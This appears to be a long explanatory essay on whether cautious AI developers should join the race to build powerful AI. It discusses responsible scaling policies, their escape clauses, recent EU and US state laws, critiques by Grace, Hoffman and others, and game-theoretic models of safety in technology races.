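A general resolution to be careful slows a developer down even when its models are harmless. An if-then rule requires little beyond testing until a test finds the dangerous ability. In the minefield, this would let everyone run until a detector goes off. METR also hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could accept the same policy. Those who fear AI get a promise to stop when the danger appears, while those who think it too early to worry can expect the tests to find nothing. The policy also makes it easier to judge developers. Karnofsky had never explained how anyone would tell a cautious developer from an incautious one, but outsiders with enough access can check whether a company ran a particular test and installed a particular safeguard.

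The approach depends on tests that reliably detect danger, but METR acknowledged that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new. Nobody could be sure, it said, of building tests that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. Testing what a model can do also does not address the question Karnofsky considered hardest, which is what the model would choose to do if it had the chance.

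### Who gets there first

The rule's effect depends heavily on who follows it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful developer is eight months from building a model that could help make a biological weapon, and a careless developer is twelve months from the same point. Proper safeguards take six months to build and need the engineers who are building the model, so all other progress stops in the meantime.

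With no rule, the careful developer can spend some of its four-month lead on safety. Suppose it spends three months, enough for half the safeguards. Following a rule that requires all of them would take six months. The table shows when each developer would have the dangerous model and how well protected the model would be.

| Regime | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 11, half the safeguards | Month 12, none |
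| Only the careful developer follows the rule | Month 14, all the safeguards | Month 12, none |
| Both follow the rule | Month 14, all the safeguards | Month 18, all the safeguards |

The effect of the rule depends on whether both developers follow it. If only the careful one does, the careless one has the dangerous model to itself for two months, with no protection. If both do, the careful developer keeps its four-month lead and both models are fully protected.

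A rule that only one developer follows can still work if the delay it causes is shorter than that developer's lead. Suppose the careful developer saw the danger coming, hired extra engineers and built half the safeguards while work on the model continued. The rule would delay the model by only three months, and the developer would finish in month 11 with every safeguard in place, a month ahead of its rival. METR thought RSPs would help developers plan this way by making them decide early which protections to work on. Planning helps less when the safeguards need a scientific discovery that nobody can schedule.

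The last row also assumes that the careless developer follows the rule honestly. If it spent two months on safeguards that only looked adequate, it would have the model in month 14, at the same time as its competitor.

### The escape clause

METR described this problem in terms that closely match the minefield, with cautious developers slowing down while incautious ones move ahead as fast as they can. It proposed writing some flexibility into the policy. A developer could keep scaling when its own policy called for a stop if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high. It would first have to exhaust every other way of preventing those risks, including intensive campaigning for regulation, and it would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits on every company, including itself. METR said that continuing to scale would be justified only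 in some scenarios.

A developer that invoked the escape clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and "that their scaling is no longer safe". It would have to be clear that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and it would be accountable for the decision to continue. METR did not explicitly say that the company must also tell the public, though an admission to all its employees would be hard to keep secret.

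In the example, the clause would move the careful developer from the second row of the table back to the first. Seeing that its rival was about to overtake it, the developer would stop building safeguards when half were done and have its model in month 11. This time, though, a leading company would have told the government that the situation was dangerous. If the government responded by imposing the rule on everybody, both developers would move to the third row.

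The admissions make the clause more than an ordinary excuse for racing, because they are embarrassing and may bring in regulators. But that also gives a company's leaders a strong reason never to conclude that the clause applies. They would be much more comfortable deciding that the test results are unclear, or that the safeguards are good enough, and ambiguous evidence makes this easy. In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that the wording had overestimated how well tests would inform the world about the danger. He had come to think that, for a long period, a company might no longer be able to show that its models were safe, but also be unable to show that they were dangerous.

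The clause does not solve the problem of Company A and Company B. If both had RSPs, each could sincerely invoke the clause because of the other, and both would go ahead. Karnofsky later offered a simpler version that would let a developer drop its commitments if somebody who had made none was close to building a more capable model. This is better in one way, because neither company could use it against a rival that was keeping similar promises. But it does not require any admissions, and he referred readers to METR for more detailed wording.

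### Conditional or immediate pause

Some people saw RSPs as a poor substitute for simply stopping, and Karnofsky partly agreed. In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a global pause on general improvements in AI capabilities, new algorithms that could contribute significantly to them, and the building of hardware for the largest training runs. Developers would resume once it was clear how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and stop again before going beyond that. He thought it might be right to continue this way for decades. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if AI arrived soon on something like the current path, and he did not think sufficient protections could be ready in time.

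He worried about a partial pause. Some countries might ban large training runs while researchers moved to others. Companies might obey the ban but keep improving chips and algorithms, so that AI advanced extraordinarily fast when it ended. If a badly designed rule depended on honesty, the people most concerned about the risks might drop out of AI development while the least concerned raced ahead, as in the second row of the table. But he would probably have welcomed a US law that stopped training runs larger than the current ones until scientists could put convincing limits on the risks, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the danger. He would have opposed a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel. He had little confidence in either judgement.

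A promise to pause under certain conditions appealed to him because he thought more people should be able to support it, including those who found the risks ridiculous, those who expected companies to handle them in time, and those who cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Once people accepted that a pause might be necessary, they could revise the conditions. He also thought regulation would be necessary, and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. *RSPs are pauses done right*, another 2023 post in favour of the policies, criticised the campaign for a pause for lacking "any sort of coherent policy position".

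Many people who shared Karnofsky's fears argued that AI was already advancing too fast and that the priority should be to persuade governments to slow it down directly. A government could limit the computing power that a company may use to train a model. This is a blunt measure, but compliance is far easier to check than whether a model is dangerous, and governments would not have to wait for researchers to develop a new science of testing. Some critics added that a company that paused until its models were safe would face the same competitive pressure to resume as it had faced not to pause. Others thought the name "responsible scaling" would lead politicians to believe that the risks were already under control.

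The two sides disagreed mainly about politics. Karnofsky treated political will as mostly given and looked for the best policy a broad coalition would accept, while his critics thought campaigners could create political will. One commenter on his post cited surveys suggesting that many people would support a strictly enforced global pause, and argued that public disapproval could shut the industry down even without good laws. Another doubted that this support would survive the job losses and stock market falls that would follow if governments also halted work on hardware. Another commenter asked how far the financial interest of Karnofsky's family in Anthropic and OpenAI explained his preference for RSPs. His position follows from the minefield picture, but it also suited those two companies better than an immediate halt.

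### The links in law by late 2026

The rules governments have since adopted look more like RSPs than a limit on training. The closest match is the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drawn up by working groups whose chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what its models can do, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with no exception for a company whose rivals are about to overtake it.

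This amounts to a conditional pause, but the company sets its own criteria and must send its justification for them to the EU's AI Office. It is also free not to sign. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under one provision that fits the minefield picture, a signatory need not protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, so a developer that publishes its model's weights also relaxes the security duties of signatories with less capable models.

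Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a company to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it does not mention stopping a company from training one.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law relies on companies' own policies. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that ignored a pause it had promised in its framework would therefore be breaking the law, but it could rewrite the framework first, as Anthropic did in 2026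 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow their own frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Both states define large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The New York State Senate's text gives the act's purpose as more transparency and concedes that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Neither state gave its officials the power to order a halt.

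The European rules apply to models on the European market, and New York's apply to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. A government project in another country that sold nothing abroad would be outside both, and Karnofsky imagined that IAIA would have to find projects of this kind.

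## The case that the picture excuses racing

The rules that governments had adopted by late 2026 don't cover every developer, so a company that wants to keep building can always point to one they leave out. Critics think people who fear AI have used this kind of reasoning to excuse the race they fear. Most of these critics were not answering Karnofsky. Ben Hoffman objected to the reasoning in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* in 2017, more than five years before the minefield post. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published the fullest critique, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), on the same day as the post.

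Grace was replying to views like those of the blogger Scott Alexander. By her summary, he argued that people worried about AI who tried to slow it down would mainly slow the United States and the most careful companies, and reckless developers would build advanced AI first. Karnofsky gives a similar reason for wanting cautious developers to build AI. peterhartree (2022), who shared Grace's essay on an online forum the next day, recommended reading it alongside Karnofsky's.

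### Everyone is the careful one

Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because Musk was worried about DeepMind, the London company that many people then thought was well ahead in AI. Hoffman feared how two such companies would affect each other. He imagined two teams, neither of which set out to be reckless. The first expects its rival to release a dangerous superintelligence, so it skips some safety steps to get there sooner. The rival trusts itself more than it trusts the first team, so when it sees that team hurrying, it rushes out its own AI, which it thinks is probably safe.

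Any developer can reason like this, so the minefield picture can justify racing by all of them at once. Karnofsky knew this, and his Companies A and B are in this position. But no step in his argument would show a developer that it had wrongly counted itself among the cautious. If twenty companies sincerely believed they were the cautious ones, all twenty would conclude that they had to stay near the front, even though only one of any two companies can be the more careful.

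The best reply is that some developers are more careful than others. Any surgeon can say that her patients would fare worse with somebody else, and a good surgeon would be right. Outsiders with enough access could compare two companies' tests and security, and might find that only one company's claim was true. The symmetry argument is strongest against developers who are the only judges of their own caution.

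Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that even an accurate ranking could mislead. "The more cautious companies today are still reckless," they write in an online supplement, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. They say observers judge Anthropic leniently because they compare it with other AI companies, and that in a normal industry nobody would praise the restraint of a company whose chief executive put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

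The supplement also undercuts Karnofsky's hope that careless companies would struggle to attract staff and customers. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still very large. In July 2025 Musk's company xAI won a contract from the US Defense Department while a version of its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler. These examples show that a reckless company can keep attracting staff and customers, but not how often that happens.

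### How talk of rivals creates them

Hoffman thought that founding OpenAI made an arms race more likely. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could have taken the time to check its work before doing anything really dangerous, but a credible competitor put that lead at risk. OpenAI also planned to publish its results, which would help other competitors, some of whom might care less about safety.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains how expectations alone might cause a race. Many people treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter therefore wants to hunt the stag if he expects the other to.

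He gives an example with two countries. Each thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and a 60% chance if the other does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, because doing so lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and it would rather win. If it expects its rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may well not be worth that. So if each expects the other to hold back, both would prefer to go slowly. But if each hears often enough that the other is bound to race, both will race, and each will see the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

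Commenters on Hoffman's essay replied that OpenAI was far from the only cause of the race. One pointed out that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu already had serious AI laboratories when OpenAI began. Another, Andrew Schreiber, thought OpenAI had mattered far less than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Go matters much more in Korean, Japanese and Chinese culture than chess does in the West, and he expected those countries' scientists and officials to respond. These replies make OpenAI less responsible, but the AlphaGo example also supports Hoffman's general point, because DeepMind cared about safety and its success still spurred others on.

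Carlsmith allows that some developers may not believe in the danger. They would race whatever they thought their rivals were doing, and would refuse an agreement to slow down. By 2025, according to Wiblin, Karnofsky had come to strongly reject the idea that everybody wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, talk of rivals does less to cause the race, but it still gives those who want to race a respectable reason. Grace made this point in Time in 2023. She wrote that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal, and that talk of an arms race makes it sound as though they need to win.

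Karnofsky wrote at length about rivals in his post, but he also wanted developers to make deals with them. People who repeat only that somebody else will build dangerous AI leave out that part of his advice.

### Races, thin ice and wooden horses

Grace also questions whether developers are in a race. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two sides. Building weapons costs each side one unit, and a side that ends up with more weapons takes everything the other has, worth ten units. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does.

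Next, she changes the game so that if anybody builds, everybody loses ten units. She calls this the suicide race, and nobody gains by building. In a third version, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything and otherwise gives the same results as the arms race. The table shows one side's average result in each game.

| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
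| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other side | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both sides | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the last column, the best choice is to copy the other side. If the other side builds, building leads to an average loss of 6 and holding back leads to a loss of 10. If the other side holds back, building leads to a loss of 1 and holding back leads to no loss.

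Grace's payoffs produce different games depending on the chance of destruction. Below 45%, a side should build regardless of what its rival does. Between 45% and 90% it should copy its rival, and above 90% it should never build. She warns that she made up the numbers, and notes that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of the research. Making extinction ten times worse, at 100 units, lowers the first threshold to about 8% but leaves the second at 90%, because the chance of destruction in this game is the same whether one side builds or both do. A side that holds back while its rival builds therefore makes no one safer. This is a very pessimistic assumption about restraint, and it favours racing.

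In a more complicated model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between making AI more powerful and making it safe, and some of the safety work benefits the other side. In one of her examples, most people would expect racing to be the best choice. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is working only on power and is somewhat more likely to use a victory badly. A side that works only on safety has no chance of winning. Working only on safety is still its best choice, because half of the benefit reaches the rival, and a halfway safe AI built by the rival is better than an unsafe one of its own.

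This result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace reports a friend's objection that it might not. The friend also argues that if there is any hope of survival, it matters so much whose values shape the future that racing could be worth a great deal of risk. Grace says the models are probably not very good, and that the right speed depends on many numbers nobody knows.

In *Time*, Katja Grace compared AI to a crowd standing on thin ice, with abundant riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might also decide to sprint.

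The ice picture closely resembles the minefield. In both, one person's haste can kill everybody, and each person is tempted to trust their own footing. The pictures differ in what being first achieves. On the ice there are enough riches for everyone, and the first person across can't make Bob step more lightly. In the minefield, a careful runner in front can warn the others, chart a path, and perhaps stop someone who is about to step on a mine. Karnofsky's argument for speed depends entirely on this ability to contain others, which the ice picture leaves out. People on the ice also only suspect that Bob will run, whereas Karnofsky takes it as given that some runners are careless. Anyone choosing between the two pictures has to decide whether a careful leader could stop a careless follower, and how sure they are that Bob will run.

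People often answered Grace by pointing out that the companies were plainly racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) replied that what people are doing may differ from what is in their interest. Chess champions may play chess very seriously at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities pull horses in isn't enough reason for a city to do the same. A race that people are running by mistake doesn't justify endangering others to win it, and it might end if someone convinced the runners of their mistake.

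Alexander has also doubted that most technologies are races. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, he observed that computers improved gradually through the work of many people and hardly changed the balance of power. The exceptions were mostly weapons developed in wartime, above all the atomic bomb. This gives Grace limited support, because Karnofsky expects AI to speed up all of science within a short time, which would make it one of the exceptions if he is right.

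### Refusal, persuasion and prohibition

Grace complains that people who fear AI have held different plans to different standards of ambition. They were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligent machine, but thought it delusional to try to persuade enough people not to build a bad one.

She lists valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. She also mentions that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have often ended up with similar restrictions without signing an agreement with each other.

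The list shows that economic value does not make a technology inevitable. It is weaker evidence about AI, which pays its developers quickly and, unlike human cloning, might give a country military power. The vaccine also shows that abstaining can harm people. No one can say how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented, but the number may well be large. Amodei's hope that AI will cure most diseases is a similar argument against abstaining, and someone who thinks the danger from AI is small could reasonably find it decisive.

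Grace doesn't think coordination needs a world government. She notes that hardly anyone eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because people know it would do them no good. If AI is likely to kill its makers, accurate information might be enough to stop most of them. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories that the danger was a "massive deal" would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

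In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept developing it. Either the signatories were not really convinced, or leaders who accept the danger do not necessarily slow down.

Even a short delay seems valuable to Grace. One extra year gives the world eight billion more person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them has to be spent on something useful. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020. Some Americans say that "we" can't slow down because China won't, and she suspects they have forgotten who else they could talk to. If China is the only thing keeping the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

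Karnofsky hoped for treaties and wanted governments to stop dangerous projects, so he did not treat prohibition as hopeless. He said much less in favor of refusal, and warned that it would probably leave incautious developers with the stronger systems.

Carlsmith gives refusal more credit. A developer might drop out because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will, or because it wants to ease the pressure on the others. It could continue doing safety research and give the results away. But the developers still in the race would pose the same danger as before, so he puts more hope in restraint that binds everyone. He thinks governments have real leverage because frontier AI needs a great many chips from a specialised supply chain. He also worries that a worldwide system of restraint could concentrate power dangerously or give authoritarian states an advantage.

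Many people go further than Karnofsky and say that speeding AI up does little harm, because others would do the same work anyway. The AI company Conjecture, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), accepts that speeding AI up might sometimes be necessary, but thinks that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe should first demand much stronger evidence than people usually do. A new developer may speed up others who are already racing, and evidence is needed to tell by how much.

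### If no runner can cross

Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that any team, however careful, could build a superintelligence with anything like modern methods and avoid a catastrophe. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that they are blunt because somebody has to state what is happening and see how the world responds.

Their book has its own picture of the race, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung is worth five times as much as the last, rising from $10 billion to $1.25 trillion, but if anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top one. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes this passage while criticising the book.

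A minefield has gaps between the mines, so it makes sense to want people who are good at charting a path to go first. If AI development is instead like climbing a ladder, a careful climber reaches the same top rung as a careless one, and a safety-minded company that stays level with its rivals only adds another climber. Grace agrees that if nobody is close to solving alignment, it does little good for the people who care most about safety to win, because their good intentions hardly matter once someone switches on a machine that will destroy humanity.

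Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, reply that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. This is a serious complaint, because the ladder illustrates the claim that present methods must fail but doesn't prove it. Karnofsky's estimate of the danger was wide enough to include worlds in which care decides the outcome. Carlsmith thinks serious work on making AI safe is worth doing even if alignment is difficult.

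Carlsmith also criticizes those who oppose restraint. If they admit that in some realistic futures humanity survives only by slowing down, he says, their plan for those futures is to die. A developer following Karnofsky's advice would want to know which kind of future it was in, but it may not be able to tell, given Karnofsky's own premise that the situation is ambiguous. Anthropic's promise in 2023 to raise the alarm if safety proved unsolvable is useful only if the company finds out in time.

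Yudkowsky and Soares write that a company that feels forced to keep racing should be begging world leaders to end the race. This is a fair test, and Amodei's calls in 2026 for binding rules and a slower pace partly meet it, though he still opposes a halt.

### Who gains from the argument

Karnofsky warned in 2021 that people would overrate competition, partly because speeding up a favoured laboratory is lucrative and exciting. Critics have applied the same warning to him.

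In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. As part of the deal, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky married her that August. She later co-founded Anthropic with her brother and is its president. According to Wikipedia, Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He has worked there on the company's responsible scaling policy. When he published the minefield post, he therefore had a family interest in two of the companies that might count as cautious runners, and he now works at one of them.

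Open Philanthropy's case for its grant to OpenAI was an early form of the argument for careful developers at the frontier. Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with one of the few industry groups advancing AI. If transformative AI came within twenty years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk. Hoffman thought that people trying to reduce the danger from AI had spent their money on the thing most likely to increase it. He noted that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety-focused organisations combined.

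A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument false, and readers can weigh for themselves the claim that incautious developers would take the lead if cautious ones stayed out. But applying that argument to a particular company requires facts that are hard to check from outside, such as how good its safeguards are and how far its rivals are behind. Insiders know the most about these things and also have the most to gain from a particular answer. Karnofsky may be right that Anthropic is walking its thin line successfully, but his judgement should persuade an outsider less than the same judgement from someone with nothing at stake.

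It is also hard to tell whether the interest produced the belief. Someone who thinks that careful companies matter will want to fund and work for them, and will make friends there. Critics have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares had a book to sell, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu were defending their own business.

Friendship may matter more than money. In a post carried on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander compared the world of AI with an imaginary "fossil fuel community", in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Grace's collection of reasons for not slowing AI includes one from him, that it would betray good friends at the AI companies. She answered that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world, so asking friends to be careful isn't a betrayal. The essay *What just happened?* argues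 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turned alignment research towards making AI more powerful. Its writer admits to a similar loyalty, having once voted down a post on the subject, probably out of fear that people working on alignment would alienate OpenAI.

Most of what Karnofsky asked for in 2022 would require an AI company to give something up. A company looking for an excuse to race would find one in his warning about falling behind, but it would have to ignore most of the rest.

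## The arithmetic of joining a dangerous race

Much of the dispute between Karnofsky and his critics is over whether a careful developer makes a catastrophe more or less likely by joining the race. The answer depends on four probabilities that nobody can measure well, but writing them down clarifies what each side has to believe.

### When joining lowers the risk

Suppose a careless developer is building powerful AI alone and will cause a disaster with probability *r*. A careful developer is deciding whether to join the race. If it joins, it wins with probability *w* and then causes a disaster with probability *c*. If it loses, the careless developer causes a disaster with probability *h*. Competition may make the careless developer hurry, so *h* is at least as large as *r*. Assume for now that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

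If the careful developer stays out, the risk is *r*. If it joins, the risk is *wc* + (1 − *w*)*h*, which is the same as *h* − *w*(*h* − *c*). Joining therefore lowers the risk only if

*w*(*h* − *c*) > *h* − *r*

The left side is the benefit of joining, measured as the chance that the careful developer wins multiplied by how much safer its AI would be than its rival's. The right side is the harm, measured as how much more dangerous the rival becomes by hurrying. Karnofsky wrote mostly about the benefit, while Hoffman's objection to OpenAI was mostly about the harm.

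Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careless developer alone would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The careful developer has a 30% chance of winning, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

| Rival's risk once it has a competitor (*h*) | Total risk if the careful developer joins | Chance of winning it needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.0% | Any |
| 22% | 18.4% | 17% |
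| 25% | 20.5% | 33% |
| 30% | 24.0% | 50% |

Joining helps if haste adds two percentage points to the rival's risk and does harm if it adds five. The turning point is a rival's risk of about 24.3%. In this example, a developer half as dangerous as its rival still makes matters worse if it makes that rival a little over a fifth more dangerous.

The careful developer may also hurry. If the rival's risk rises only to 22% and the careful developer's own risk stays at 10%, joining lowers the total risk by 1.6 points. But if pressure raises the careful developer's risk to 16%, the total is 20.2%, slightly higher than if it had stayed out. The careful developer could still truthfully say that its AI was safer than its rival's.

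Joining can't help unless *c* is below *r*. Otherwise, both possible winners are at least as dangerous as the careless developer would have been alone. A company that wants to know whether it did good by joining should therefore compare the danger it poses with the danger its rival would have posed without competition. This is difficult because nobody can observe how the rival would have behaved.

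The main disagreement is over the size of *h* − *r*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, which would make the gap large. The commenters who replied to Hoffman in effect thought the gap was small in OpenAI's case. Amodei's race to the top could even push *h* below *r*, and joining would then help even if the careful developer never won. How much careful companies have sped up their rivals by entering the race is an empirical question.

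Joining and staying are also different decisions. Suppose the careful developer joined when it shouldn't have, and the rival's risk rose to 25%. If the careful developer now leaves and the rival doesn't slow down again, the overall risk rises from 20.5% to 25%. So someone could consistently believe that a company should never have started and that it should not close now.

All this assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in Karnofsky's minefield any developer can cause one. Suppose both developers release their AI, with independent risks of 10% and 20%, and neither hurries. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, compared with 20% if the careful developer stays out. Unless the careful developer can contain the others, taking part only adds to the risk. To break even, it would have to reduce its rival's risk from 20% to about 11%.

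### How much safety a lead can buy

The break-even condition takes each developer's risk as given. In *Racing to the precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tried to work out how competition might determine that risk. The paper came out in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a version appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

In their model, each team has a capability, or skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. The safety level is also the probability that this AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

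A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity* towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.5. That gives the second team nearly a 50% chance of building a successful AI, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.5. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it will overtake.

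To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its own safety. If it lowers its safety to 0.6, the other team can win only by going below 0.3, for a payoff of less than 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the other team 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it no longer gains by overtaking.

More generally, if the leader's safety is *s*, its lead is *d* and enmity is *e*, the second team can get just under *s* − *d* by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by conceding, so it concedes if *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. If enmity were 1 in the example, the leader's safety would be 0.3 and the chance of disaster 70%.

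This supports Karnofsky's view that a lead allows a developer to be careful. But it also means that good intentions don't guarantee caution, because a leader with a small lead over a hostile rival cuts corners on safety to stay ahead.

The model can't show whether a careful developer should join, because every team in it would choose full safety if it had no competitors. Cutting corners would gain a lone team nothing. In the break-even condition, *r* would then be zero, and a second team could only increase the danger. Karnofsky, however, was worried about a developer that would be dangerous even without competitors.

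In the paper's formulas, the danger also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table gives the chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
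| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks with safety. If every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, where a small sacrifice of safety can decide the result. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than cutting corners. The winner of a large field is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to take risks.

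### Luck, laggards and safety research

In *Racing to the precipice* the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a higher score only improves a state's chances. Without luck, its model matches the original's safety levels for both the leader and the laggard. The more luck there is, the less a state gains by cutting corners, and the safer the race usually becomes.

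When luck also affects who wins, publicly known capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if small differences in performance are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge helps, because a state far behind can see that gambling is pointless. Secrecy can mislead a state into racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

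In one of their extensions, which is closer to the minefield, the loser's safety affects the chance of disaster as well as the winner's, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care. They don't model the decision whether to enter the race, though they note that staying out might be the best choice for some states.

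*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can wait and learn more about a technology before deploying it. How fast they learn depends partly on chance. In each period, a state can hold back, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which gives it a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

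They found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, where enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard may wait, and above 20%, the leader may wait too. Safety research that cut the risk from just above 17% to just below it would lead the laggard to deploy, and the overall chance of a disaster would rise. Economists call this risk compensation.

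This complicates Karnofsky's advice to spread safety techniques widely, because sharing a half-finished technique could lead someone to deploy an AI they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. But once the technology is safe enough that everyone would deploy it anyway, further improvements do reduce the risk. Where enmity is high, states are already willing to take chances, so safety research starts to reduce the risk sooner.

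A comfortable lead doesn't necessarily make the leader safe either. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it already has, it may gamble before it falls further behind, whereas a laggard with little hope of winning tends to hold back. The risk can be lower if the more capable laggard catches up, because it can then wait and deploy something it understands better. A careful developer that pulls ahead of a hostile, capable rival might therefore provoke the reckless behaviour it hoped to prevent.

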